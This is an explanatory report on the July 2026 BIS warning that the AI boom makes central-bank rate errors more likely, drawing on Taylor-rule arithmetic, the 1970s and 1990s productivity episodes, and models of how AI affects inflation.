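# The July 2026 BIS warning that the AI boom raises the risk of interest-rate errors

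## How a central bank sets an interest rate, and what it cannot observe

On 28 July 2026, four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks, warned that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the risk that central banks will set interest rates too low or too high for the economy. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) argue that AI affects spending and productive capacity at the same time, which makes the signals central banks rely on harder to read. They call the danger "policy miscalibration"; a plainer name is rate error. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was to finish a policy meeting on 29 July, and the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan were due to meet on 30 July, as Axios noted in *Why AI makes central banking tougher*.

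The BIS was founded in 1930 and belongs to 63 central banks, whose countries account for about 95% of world GDP. It acts as a bank for them, gives them a place to meet and employs economists who study their common problems, but it does not set any country's interest rate. A BIS Bulletin is a short technical paper, usually by staff, and carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. The July warning therefore represents the views of only the four people who signed it. However, they thank Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, for comments on the text, and he made a similar point in September. He said that AI does not change central banks' mandates but makes economies harder to interpret, according to The Star's *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

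### From the policy rate to prices

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States, it is a target range, a quarter of a percentage point wide, for the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of the Federal Reserve's governors and some of its regional presidents, chooses the range. The Federal Reserve then steers the market rate by paying interest on the money that banks keep with it. Banks have little reason to lend for less than the Federal Reserve pays them, as it explains in *Monetary Policy*.

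The policy rate is an overnight rate. It affects households and firms, which borrow for longer, because lenders price longer loans according to where they expect the policy rate to go. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) describes the steps as Bank of England staff understand them. The rate on a two-year mortgage follows the two-year market rate, plus a margin for risk. When rates rise, borrowing costs more and saving pays better, so some households put off spending and some firms shelve investment projects that no longer cover their financing costs. Asset prices also fall. A surprise rise of one percentage point in the UK policy rate lowers share prices by 4% to 10% on average, and house prices by about 4%. UK households tend to spend about 5 pence of each additional pound of wealth, so falling share and house prices reduce spending a little further, and rising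 prices increase it. Economists call this the wealth effect.

Most of these decisions depend on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. Burr and Willems give the example of a saver who earns 2% when prices are about to rise by 5%. After a year, the savings will buy about 3% less, so the saver may as well spend the money now. So a central bank that holds its policy rate steady while expected inflation rises is in effect loosening policy. To tighten, it has to raise the policy rate by more than inflation has risen.

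Weaker spending then slows inflation by creating slack. With more people looking for work, employers have less need to bid up wages, and competition between firms passes the lower costs on to customers. In an overheated economy, with staff on overtime and machines running at capacity, wages and prices rise faster. These effects take time because many prices and wages change infrequently. Before the pandemic, only about 20% of UK prices changed in any given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. This slow adjustment is also why a central bank can affect output and jobs. If every price adjusted at once, a change in the policy rate would affect only prices.

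Central bankers often say a rate change takes 18 to 24 months to feed through to inflation. Mann (2023), in *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy*, traces the idea of "long and variable" lags to the economist Milton Friedman in 1961 and calls it a sort of "folk wisdom" that deserved another look. Burr and Willems give one reason the delay may be shorter. Firms that seldom change their prices have to think ahead, so the prospect of a slowdown can hold prices down today. The 18-to-24-month figure is therefore rough, but taken at face value it means that a decision made in late July 2026 would have its full effect on inflation at some point between late January and late July 2028.

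A central bank that waited for inflation to appear would thus act a year or two late. It has to set today's rate for the economy it expects later, and the Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* allows for acting pre-emptively when something has happened that will change inflation and employment but has not done so yet. Good policy therefore depends on a good forecast. The Bank of England now evaluates its past forecasts in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), partly because a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended that staff point out significant forecast errors and their sources.

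### Benchmarks that nobody can measure

Spending pushes prices up when it exceeds what the economy can supply. Forecasting inflation therefore requires both a forecast of spending and a figure for how much the economy can supply, which no statistical office can collect.

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. If an economy could produce 100 and produces 99, the gap is −1% and there is some slack; if it produces 101, the gap is +1% and inflation will tend to rise. Statisticians can measure what factories and offices produced last quarter, but not what they could have produced, because that output never existed. Definitions of potential output also differ. The Federal Reserve's guides describe it as output when the economy is making full use of its resources, while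 the Philadelphia Fed, one of its regional banks, measures the gap against an imaginary economy in which prices and wages adjust freely. Actual output is uncertain too, because the data arrive late and are later revised, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule*.

The natural rate of interest, or neutral rate, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. A policy rate of 4% with inflation at 2% is a real rate of about 2%, which stimulates the economy if the natural rate is 3% and holds it back if the natural rate is 1%. No market quotes the natural rate, so economists infer it from how the economy behaves, or from where forecasters expect interest rates to settle in the long run, and it can change while they are estimating it. In October 2026 the Bank of Japan's deputy governor, Shinichi Uchida,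 said that AI might affect Japan's natural rate but that the size of the effect remained uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Bank of Japan says AI boom may have eased financial conditions* (2026).

Unemployment also has a natural rate, which is the rate consistent with stable inflation. It is never zero, because some people are always between jobs or have skills that don't match the vacancies. The FOMC has a numerical goal of 2% a year for inflation but deliberately sets none for employment. The Federal Reserve says this is because the highest sustainable level of employment depends mostly on things outside monetary policy, which may change over time and "may not be directly measurable". Instead, FOMC members publish their estimates of the long-run unemployment rate.

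Technology makes all of these estimates harder. *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*, a 2018 Federal Reserve guide, lists new technologies and demographic change among the forces that move workers and capital between industries. According to the guide, these shifts make it difficult to measure potential output and both natural rates accurately, and to separate permanent changes from passing ones. The BIS economists' warning applies this general point to AI.

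### The Taylor rule

To see how much a wrong estimate matters, it helps to have a formula that turns estimates into an interest rate. The best known is the Taylor rule. The economist John Taylor showed in 1993 that a simple equation came fairly close to what the Federal Reserve had done from 1987 through 1992. With an inflation goal of 2%, it reads:

policy rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

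All terms are in per cent. The first two add up to the neutral policy rate, at which the real rate equals the natural rate. The third adds half a point for each point by which inflation exceeds the target. Because inflation is also one of the first two terms, a one-point rise in inflation raises the prescribed rate by 1.5 points, so the real rate rises too, as tightening requires. The last term adds half a point for each per cent by which output exceeds potential and subtracts half a point for each per cent by which it falls short. Taylor assumed a constant natural rate of 2%, so his rule gives 4% when inflation is at its 2% target and output is at potential.

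Suppose an economy has inflation of 3%, a natural rate of 1% and an output gap of zero. The rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0, or 4.5%. Productivity then seems to pick up, and the central bank concludes that potential output has moved 1% ahead of actual output. It therefore puts the gap at −1% and sets the rate at 4.0%. But spending has kept pace with potential output, so the gap is still zero, and the natural rate has risen to 1.5% without anyone noticing. The rule gives 5.0% with the correct figures, so the bank's rate is one percentage point too low. Half of the error comes from the gap and half from the natural rate.

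| Inflation at 3% throughout | Natural rate | Output gap | Policy rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| What the bank believes | 1.0% | −1% | 4.0% |
| The true state of the economy | 1.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

The error looks worse in real terms. With the policy rate at 4.0% and inflation at 3%, the real rate is 1%, which matches the bank's estimate of the natural rate, so the bank thinks its policy is neutral. But the real rate is actually half a point below the natural rate, so the bank is stimulating an economy that has no slack and whose inflation is already above the goal. Because of the lags, the bank may not discover the error for a year or more.

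The bank can also set the rate too high. If the last two rows of the table are swapped, the bank believes in a higher natural rate and no slack, while the economy actually has a natural rate of 1% and a gap of −1%. The bank then sets 5.0% when the right rate is 4.0%, and some people lose their jobs unnecessarily.

A wrong estimate of the natural rate of unemployment leads to a similar error. As a rule of thumb, unemployment falls by half a point when the output gap rises by one point, so the Federal Reserve also gives a version of Taylor's equation in which the last term is the natural unemployment rate minus the actual one. If unemployment has risen from 4% to 4.5% and the bank still puts the natural rate at 4%, it will see slack and set its interest rate half a point lower. If the natural rate has also risen to 4.5%, there is no slack, and the interest rate is half a point too low.

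No central bank sets its rate by plugging numbers into this equation. Taylor wrote that following a rule mechanically was not practical, and the FOMC consults several rules along with much other information. The size of the error also depends on the rule. The "balanced-approach" rule, which the Federal Reserve also describes, gives the output gap twice the weight. Under that rule, the bank in the example would set 3.5% instead of 5.0%, and the error would grow to 1.5 percentage points.

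A central bank can avoid relying on estimates of the natural rate and potential output by using the "first-difference" rule, which its advocates like for that reason. The rule starts from last quarter's policy rate and adjusts it for inflation and for the growth of output over the past year. According to research that the Federal Reserve cites, it typically leads to larger swings in employment and inflation than the Taylor rule, unless the central bank's estimates of the natural rate and potential output are seriously wrong, which is the situation the BIS economists worry about. However, faster growth raises the policy rate under this rule whether it comes from a surge in spending or from workers producing more per hour, even though the latter need not be inflationary.

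A central bank can hardly avoid judging productivity, but even if it knew for certain that productivity had risen, it might not know whether to raise or lower its policy rate. Higher productivity enters the Taylor rule in two places, with opposite signs. It raises potential output, and each 1% by which spending falls short of potential lowers the policy rate by half a point. It may also raise the natural rate, if firms want to borrow more to invest and households spend more because they expect to be richer, and any such rise is added to the policy rate in full. In the example, a true output gap of −1% and a true natural rate of 1.5% would return the policy rate to its starting point of 4.5%. If the natural rate had risen by more than half a point, the same productivity gain would have called for a higher policy rate, and if it had risen by less, a lower one.

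## 1965 to 2000: Productivity surprises and interest rates before AI

Twice before AI, US productivity growth changed years before the official figures showed it. Around 1970 it slowed, and the Federal Reserve set its policy rate as if the economy had more spare capacity than it did. In the mid-1990s productivity growth picked up, and Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, persuaded the FOMC not to raise the policy rate in 1996. By 2000 he was raising the rate, partly because productivity was growing so fast.

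### The slowdown of the 1970s

US output grew by an average of 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969, and economists came to treat that pace as normal. The Council of Economic Advisers, which produced the official estimates of potential output, assumed that potential would grow by 4% a year until the end of 1969, and raised the figure to 4.3% in 1970. From 1970 to 1998 output grew by 2.8% a year. The Council lowered its estimate late and in small steps, reaching 3% only in 1979. Potential output is a level, so errors in estimating its growth add up. If the growth estimate is one percentage point too high every year, the estimated level is about 5% too high after five years.

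Athanasios Orphanides, then a Federal Reserve economist, calculated in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000) how such mistakes would have affected a Taylor rule. For each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, he applied the rule first to the figures the government had published at the time and then to the revised data available in October 1999. In 1969 the official output gap showed about two percentage points more slack than the revised one, and by 1975 the difference exceeded ten points. Because the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, this error alone lowered the prescribed rate by one point at the start of the decade and by more than five at the worst. Early inflation figures were also more than a point too low in the two years before inflation rose sharply in 1974, which lowered the prescribed rate by at least another 1.5 points.

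With the data available at the time, the Taylor rule gives interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set. John Taylor had calculated from revised data that his rule implied much higher rates in the 1970s, and had concluded that following it would have helped the Federal Reserve avoid inflation. Orphanides answered that nobody could have followed that version of the rule, because the revised data did not yet exist.

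Productivity was only part of the problem. The first estimates of actual output were too low, which accounts for as much as five points of the error in 1975. The Council also assumed that an unemployment rate of 4% was consistent with stable prices, but the Congressional Budget Office later put the natural rate for the early 1970s at about 6%. Economists at the time estimated that each point of excess unemployment meant three points of lost output, so a two-point error about unemployment added six points to estimated slack.

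The imaginary slack influenced decisions. When the FOMC met on 18 August 1970, the economy had stopped shrinking but inflation was still above 4%. Near the end of the meeting, members were split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because staff forecasts implied that output would be 5.5% to 6% below potential by the second quarter of 1971. The committee eased, with three members dissenting. Its directive still called for lower inflation, and members who believed in that much slack saw no conflict between easing policy and reducing inflation.

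The Taylor rule also gives a rough idea of how much inflation results. Inflation can only settle once the real interest rate equals the natural rate, and under the rule this happens when the last two terms cancel out:

0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × perceived output gap = 0

If the bank perceives an output gap of −6% when the true gap is zero, inflation settles at 8%, where high inflation raises the prescribed rate by as much as the imaginary slack lowers it. Actual inflation swung widely around that level. Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, reports that US consumer prices rose 3.3% in 1972, 11.0% in 1974, 5.8% in 1976 and 13.5% in 1980. By his measure, the real policy rate was negative in every year from 1973 to 1979.

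Orphanides later repeated the exercise using unemployment in place of output and the forecasts Federal Reserve staff had prepared for the FOMC. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (2002), he found that between 1969 and 1979 the staff underestimated the coming year's inflation by about one percentage point on average. A simple real-time estimate of the natural rate of unemployment was a little more than a point too low. In this version of the rule, each one-point error has the same effect as raising the inflation target by three points. Together, the two errors unintentionally turn a 2% target into one of about 8% in effect.

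### How much of the inflation did the error cause?

Most economists now accept that a fair judgement of 1970s policy has to use data from the time, but they disagree about which data. Taylor objected in 2000 that the Council's estimates had become political in the late 1960s and that serious analysts, including Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) report this objection in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* and looked for better figures from the same years. They found that by 1975 published research had settled on a natural unemployment rate of about 5.5%, compared with the Council's 4.0% and a later official estimate of 6.2%. They also calculated output gaps by fitting a straight trend line to past output, the usual method at the time. With these gaps, the Taylor rule prescribes higher rates than the Federal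 Reserve set. They also found that the Federal Reserve cut its rate by more for each point of slack than Taylor's formula does, and that it expected recessions to bring inflation down faster than the recessions did.

Their figures can be used to divide the error roughly in two. The Council's natural rate was 2.2 points too low, and researchers had corrected 1.5 points of that by 1975, mainly because they could see that the make-up of the labour force had changed. The productivity slowdown, which they could not yet see, accounts for much of the remaining 0.7 points, so the part of the error that was hard to avoid was much smaller than the whole. By the rules of thumb above, 0.7 points of unemployment is about two points of output gap, or one percentage point on the policy rate.

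*Discussion of "Falling Behind the Curve"* (Bordo and Orphanides, 2013) summarises a 2008 conference discussion of whether the Federal Reserve used the Council's figures at all. The economist Jeremy Rudd defended the figures as the ones policymakers had in mind. Matthew Shapiro recalled that Burns often spoke of the "so-called natural rate". Christina Romer argued that the wrong natural rate was a symptom of bad ideas, above all the idea that monetary policy was not effective. She also pointed out that the inflation began in 1965, which fits Orphanides's account poorly. Consumer prices were already rising by 5.4% in 1969, when the official gap was off by only about two points. By his own rule of thumb, an error of that size explains inflation of about 4%.

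Nelson's explanation is close to Romer's. He read American and British newspapers to find out what officials believed, and concluded that they blamed inflation on costs and special events, such as union demands and oil prices, and so did not look to monetary policy to reduce it. He calls this "monetary policy neglect" and treats the mismeasured output gap as a supplementary explanation. Bullard and Eusepi (2003), in *Did the Great Inflation occur despite policymaker commitment to a Taylor rule?*, give productivity more weight. In their model, the central bank follows a Taylor-type rule and has to learn that productivity growth has slowed, and they attribute a "substantial portion" of the rise in inflation to the surprise. The misread slowdown probably made the inflation of the 1970s worse and longer, but it does not explain how the inflation began, and policymakers could have obtained better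 estimates by 1975.

### Greenspan's case against the productivity figures

Output per hour grew by only 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995, and in early 1996 the Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of 1.2% a year until 2002. Meanwhile, firms were spending heavily on computers, and Greenspan came to suspect that they were getting more out of this investment than the statistics showed. He explained his reasoning in FOMC meetings, and *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) quotes the transcripts at length with light editing.

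Greenspan started from what businesspeople told him. In December 1992 he suggested to the FOMC that firms had owned powerful computers for years but were only now getting the software to use them well. Three years later he added an argument from the economist Paul David, that factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their work around them. Greenspan thought computers were following the same course, but he presented this as a hypothesis that might take five to ten years to confirm. The productivity figures did not support it, though he considered the data "lousy".

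He could check the data against profits. If a firm raises hourly pay by 4% without raising its price or reducing its profit margin, it must be getting about 4% more output from each hour of work, unless its other costs have fallen. In the mid-1990s profits were rising quickly and inflation was stable, which was hard to reconcile with productivity growth of about 1%. The figures for 1998 later fitted the same pattern. Hourly compensation at non-financial corporations rose by 4% and productivity by 3.8%, so their labour cost per unit rose by only 0.2%.

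In 1996 Greenspan asked two staff economists to break productivity down by type of business. The resulting study, Corrado and Slifman's *Decomposition of productivity and unit costs* (1996), suggested that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. This category includes many law firms and medical practices, and few people believed that lawyers and doctors had been getting less productive since the 1970s. Because their revenue is fairly easy to count, suspicion fell on the price indexes that statisticians use to turn revenue into quantities. If a price index rises too fast, measured output grows too slowly, and so does measured productivity.

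This argument did not show that productivity had recently accelerated. If statisticians had been missing service output for twenty years, the published growth rate had been too low all along. True output and true potential output would both have been higher than the figures, and the slack between them would have been no larger. The study did show that the data were unreliable, and it implied that true inflation was lower than reported. Greenspan still relied on profits and what firms told him as evidence of the acceleration.

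Later data revisions supported his view. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates of average annual productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 that were published at different times. The estimate was 0.89% in September 1996 and 1.40% in February 2000, after statisticians had begun to count software as investment. It is now 1.51%. The revision for 1996 was even larger. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first estimates showed annual productivity growth slowing from 3.4% to 0.4% between the third quarters of 1995 and 1996, but the revised data show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

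### What the FOMC did in 1996

The FOMC doubled its policy rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and early 1995 to prevent inflation from rising, then cut it to 5.25%. In July 1996, its members expected growth to slow and unemployment to stay about the same, according to the Federal Reserve's *Humphrey-Hawkins section 1* (1996), part of a regular report to Congress. Instead, unemployment fell to 5.1% in August, its lowest in seven years (Tran, *How the Fed helped the US*, 1996). Fed staff put the natural rate of unemployment between 5.5% and 6%. Under the version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment, being that far below the natural rate adds 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to the prescribed interest rate.

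In the second half of 1996, a "substantial minority" of the FOMC wanted to tighten, according to a book by Ben Bernanke quoted by the St. Louis Fed. The members present on 24 September included Laurence Meyer, a forecaster and recently appointed governor, and Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996). The staff and most of Greenspan's colleagues doubted his account of productivity, but he persuaded the committee to leave the rate at 5.25%. The following February he was still telling them that the one thing they knew about the official productivity data "is that they are wrong".

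For years the doubters made two main arguments. One was that the gains might be temporary. Productivity usually jumps when firms come out of a recession, because they can produce more before they have to hire. David Stockton of the Federal Reserve's staff had warned Greenspan in 1992 that in the early 1980s many people had mistaken such a jump for a lasting improvement. In March 1998 the research director, Michael Prell, still expected productivity to fall back towards its old trend, and Meyer worried that labour costs would then rise faster.

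The other argument was that even a lasting gain lowers inflation only for a time. Faster productivity growth reduces the cost of each unit while pay lags behind. Once pay catches up, that benefit ends, and if unemployment is still below its natural rate, inflation starts to rise. Donald Kohn, then the director of monetary affairs, showed the FOMC a simulation in which productivity growth rose by a full point for ten years and inflation still eventually picked up. Stockton's statistical work suggested that the lag could be long, because productivity gains at first raised profit margins and had little effect on pay.

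Greenspan was right about the size of the productivity gain, and the doubters were too cautious. As late as May 1999, Meyer called the staff's estimate of 2.25% trend growth "too aggressive for my taste", but within a year the staff had raised it above 3%. Yet the policy that followed from Greenspan's view was tighter than its reputation suggests. The FOMC raised its policy rate to 5.5% in March 1997 and did not lower it as inflation fell. The real policy rate climbed to about 3% that year, as high as at the peak of the 1994–95 tightening. Greenspan's argument had prevented a rate rise in 1996 but had not led to a cut. The FOMC next cut rates in late 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed.

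### Why faster productivity became a reason to raise rates

In June 1998 Greenspan told the FOMC that it had underestimated spending as well as productivity, and that the two mistakes were connected. When productivity speeds up, investors expect higher profits for years to come and pay more for shares straight away. Households then spend more because they are wealthier, and firms invest more to keep up. At first he called this a "virtuous circle", because rising productivity was also holding prices down.

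Expected profits raise share prices immediately, but output rises only as the productivity gains arrive. Greenspan explained this problem in November 1999. If households kept spending the same share of their income, higher productivity would raise incomes and output together without putting pressure on prices. But the wealth effect leads them to save less of their income, so demand grows by more than supply. Employers can meet the additional demand for a while by hiring unemployed people. When they run short of people to hire, pay rises faster than productivity and inflation follows.

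At the FOMC's May 1999 meeting, Richmond Fed president Alfred Broaddus argued that people who expect higher incomes borrow and spend before the output exists, so "interest rates need to rise to keep demand from becoming excessive". In Taylor rule terms, he was arguing that the natural rate of interest had risen. Greenspan wanted to wait because he could find no sign of inflation. But between June 1999 and May 2000 the FOMC raised its federal funds rate target six times, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Greenspan himself proposed the last and largest increase, of half a point.

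| | Policy rate | Unemployment | Staff estimate of trend productivity growth | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | 5.25% | 5.1% (August) | 1% to 1.5% | about 3% |
| December 1997 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 1% to 1.5% | 1% to 2% |
| May 1999 | 4.75% | 4.2% | 2.25% | about 2% |
| May 2000 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 3.2% (March) | 3% to 4% |

Anderson and Kliesen found nothing in the material prepared for the FOMC that showed a wealth effect as strong as the new argument required, and Greenspan acknowledged that economists at the New York Fed and the Board in Washington disagreed about it. Anderson and Kliesen also criticized the committee for tightening against inflation that had not yet appeared. Consumer price inflation did reach 3% to 4% from early 2000, but energy prices had risen too, and the staff expected core inflation to return to 2% in 2001.

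Edward Gramlich, another governor, explained in June 2000 why 6.5% might be enough. He added core inflation of 2% to a long-run real interest rate of 4%, which he inferred from bond yields, and got a policy rate of 6% for an economy in balance. The other half point was meant to restrain the boom. Had he used the constant natural rate of 2% that Taylor had assumed, the neutral policy rate would have been only 4%, and 6.5% would have been very tight. In August, Stockton added that investors had probably anticipated the productivity gains already, so share prices would not boost spending further. Spending slowed sharply late that year, a recession followed in 2001, and by January 2002 the policy rate was down to 1.75%. The recession alone does not prove that 6.5% was an error, since share prices had been so high that they could have fallen without tight policy from the FOMC.

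Policymakers still compare the two halves of this episode. In May 2026, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee distinguished a surprise productivity gain, as in 1995, from an expected one, as in 1999, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026).

### How much cheap imports helped

Along with productivity, a strong dollar and the Asian financial crisis held prices down in the late 1990s. The strong dollar made imports cheaper, and the crisis weakened demand for goods and oil around the world. In February 1998 Prell named cheap imports alongside productivity as reasons to expect low inflation. Greenspan argued in early 1999 that excess capacity abroad was holding down the prices of traded goods, and that American firms had lost nearly all their power to raise prices.

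Meyer thought that this help was temporary, and in October 1999 he listed nine reasons to expect higher inflation, including a rebound in import prices, higher energy and commodity prices, and rising costs for employee benefits. The events of 2000 partly support him. Inflation rose even though the staff's estimate of productivity growth was higher than ever, so productivity alone cannot have kept inflation at 1% to 2% in the years before. But a strong dollar does not directly explain why labour costs per unit barely rose in 1998. That required American workers to produce almost 4% more per hour, though cheap imports may have helped by making pay rises go further. Productivity kept domestic costs flat, and imports and oil probably explain much of why inflation fell as low as it did. A central bank with the same productivity boom but rising import prices would have had a harder time in 1996.

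### Rules that depend less on estimates

Orphanides concluded from the 1970s that central banks should rely less on quantities they cannot observe. At the 2008 conference he said policy would have been much better in that decade if the Federal Reserve had followed a Taylor rule with the output gap removed. With John Williams, another Federal Reserve economist, he looked for rules that work tolerably well even when the estimates are bad. In *Robust monetary policy rules with unknown natural rates* (2003), they tested rules in a model of the US economy in which the central bank misjudges the natural rates of interest and unemployment. Underestimating the size of these misjudgements led to worse results than overestimating it. They therefore recommended difference rules, a family that includes the Federal Reserve's first-difference rule.

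Such a rule adjusts the existing policy rate, so it doesn't need an estimate of the level of potential output. It does need an estimate of potential growth, but a mistake about growth does less damage than a mistake about the level. Suppose the rule gives equal weight to inflation and growth, as the Federal Reserve's version does, and the central bank believes potential growth is 4.3% when it is actually 2.8%. Each quarter, growth looks 1.5 points too slow. The rule keeps lowering the policy rate until inflation is 1.5 points above target, which offsets the apparent shortfall in growth. With a 2% target, inflation settles at 3.5%. Under the Taylor rule, a six-point error in the output gap leads to inflation of 8%.

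Orphanides found elsewhere that Federal Reserve policy in the 1980s and 1990s was already closer to rules that respond to growth than to the classic Taylor rule. But in the late 1990s, a difference rule would have led to the opposite mistake. The staff's estimate of productivity growth was about a percentage point too low in 1996, so healthy growth would have looked excessive, and the rule would have kept raising the policy rate until inflation was a percentage point below target. To avoid that, the FOMC would still have needed someone to argue that the productivity figures were wrong.

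## 2024 to 2026: What economic models say AI does to inflation

Economists who model AI mostly agree on how it could move prices. They differ over who expects the gains, how long firms need to realise them and how much people spend if machines take over their work, and these assumptions determine whether inflation rises or falls in their models. FOMC members faced the same problem in 1999, when they argued about whether Americans were spending the gains from computers before those gains had arrived.

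### Spending now, supply later

AI can raise spending and prices before it makes anyone more productive. Companies building data centres bid up the prices of chips, electricity and metals. Their shares may also rise, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Households that expect AI to raise their incomes can spend some of that money early by saving less or borrowing more.

AI lowers inflation mainly by reducing the work needed to produce each unit of output, which lowers its cost. It can also lower inflation through fear, because workers who think AI may replace them have reason to save more and accept smaller pay rises.

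| Channel | Effect on inflation | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buildout competes for chips, power and materials | Up | During construction |
| Higher share prices make households richer | Up | As soon as share prices rise |
| Households spend income they expect to earn later | Up | As soon as they expect it |
| Firms assign staff to preparing for AI | Up | Before AI raises their output |
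| Each unit takes less work, so supply grows | Down | Gradually, as firms learn to use AI |
| People who fear for their jobs spend less | Down | As soon as the fear spreads |
| Workers have less power to bargain over pay | Down | Gradually |

In the July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues say that AI could therefore raise inflation first and lower it later. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, described the same sequence on 19 November 2026. He said the buildout was raising demand and inflation, while productivity might hold prices down only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Jefferson gave no timeline, but the right policy rate depends on the timing. With the usual lag, a decision made in December 2026 has its full effect in the second half of 2028, when AI may have added a lot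 to supply or very little.

### Expected gains and surprises

Two of the bulletin's four authors, Iñaki Aldasoro and Leonardo Gambacorta, had worked on this question two years earlier with Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees. Their 2024 paper, *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, treats AI as a permanent rise in productivity, larger in some industries than in others, and calculates the effects on output and prices.

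To set each industry's productivity gain, the economists adapted an existing index of exposure to AI. The index uses a survey that asked whether each of ten AI applications could help with each of 52 abilities people use at work. An ability's score, from 0 to 10, is the sum of its ten answers. An occupation's score is the average over the abilities it requires, and an industry's score depends on which occupations it employs. Finance and insurance score near the top, and agriculture and transport near the bottom. The economists then distributed an economy-wide productivity gain across industries according to these scores and let it build up over ten years.

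Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues described the rest of the model in slides for an October 2024 conference. Households work, consume, save and invest. Firms sell slightly different products, so each can set its own price, and they buy inputs from other industries in proportions taken from US data. The central bank follows a Taylor-type rule. The economists ran the model twice, first assuming that households and firms do not anticipate the gains, then assuming that they do.

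When nobody expects the gains, inflation falls at first, because firms' costs drop straight away while people still base their spending on the incomes they are used to. The central bank therefore lowers its policy rate. As incomes rise, demand catches up because households consume more and firms invest more. Inflation becomes moderately higher, and the central bank has to raise the policy rate above its starting point. When people do expect the gains, they start spending before firms can produce more, so inflation rises immediately.

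The same productivity gain can raise or lower the policy rate, depending on whether households expect it. Suppose an economy can produce 100 today and will be able to produce 102 in two years. If households expect this and raise total spending to 101 now, the output gap is +1%, and the Taylor rule adds half a point to the policy rate. If the gain comes as a surprise, spending may still be 100 when the economy can already produce 102. The gap is then about −2%, and the rule subtracts a full point.

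In this model, expectations determine whether AI raises or lowers inflation at first, but not where inflation ends up. The industry in which productivity rises matters more. The same rise in aggregate productivity increases output twice as much if it comes in industries that make consumer goods as in those that make investment goods. An industry's initial exposure to AI is a poor predictor of how much its output eventually grows, which depends more on demand from the rest of the economy and the prices of its inputs. The results change little whether AI mainly makes labour or capital more productive.

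The model fits the present boom less well than its headline result suggests. In the model, when people expect the gains from AI, investment takes time to pick up, so the early rise in demand comes mainly from consumers. In the actual boom, companies rushed to build data centres. The model also leaves out this construction, because it treats AI as a rise in productivity that nobody has to pay for first. Its prediction of early inflation may still be right, but for a different reason.

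The 2026 bulletin repeats the idea that standard models suggest AI tends to be inflationary, because households consume more in anticipation of higher incomes. It adds that consumption rises even if only investors anticipate the gains from AI, because share prices go up and make households wealthier. According to the bulletin, the effect could weaken or reverse if the productivity boom is larger than people expected, or if households cut back because they fear for their jobs.

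A larger-than-expected boom works like the surprise in the 2024 paper, because the effect on inflation depends on how the productivity gain compares with what people expected. A productivity rise of one percentage point a year would hold inflation down if markets had expected half a point, but might not if they had expected two. A central bank therefore has to estimate both how much AI will raise productivity and how much people expect it to.

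### Why productivity may fall before it rises

A firm that buys access to an AI model has to train staff, tidy up its data and reorganise work before it becomes more productive. In *The productivity J-curve* (2021), which the bulletin cites as a reason why gains may build only gradually, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how this affects official figures. The preparation is an investment, but statisticians count the hours spent on it without counting most of its value as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

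Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit a year. It moves five of them to preparing for AI:

| Year | Employees making goods | Employees preparing for AI | Units per goods worker | Total units | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 1.03 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 1.06 | 104 | 1.04 |
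| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.08 | 108 | 1.08 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 5%, although no worker has become worse at their job. In the third year, it rises by 6%. Goods workers have improved by only 3%, and the rest of the increase comes from other staff returning to production. A central bank that took these figures at face value would first conclude that AI was failing and then overestimate how well it was working.

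The dip can also raise inflation. In the first year, the firm still pays 100 salaries but has only 95 units to sell. To keep selling 100, it has to hire five more people. Across the economy, people have at least as much money to spend as before, but fewer goods to spend it on.

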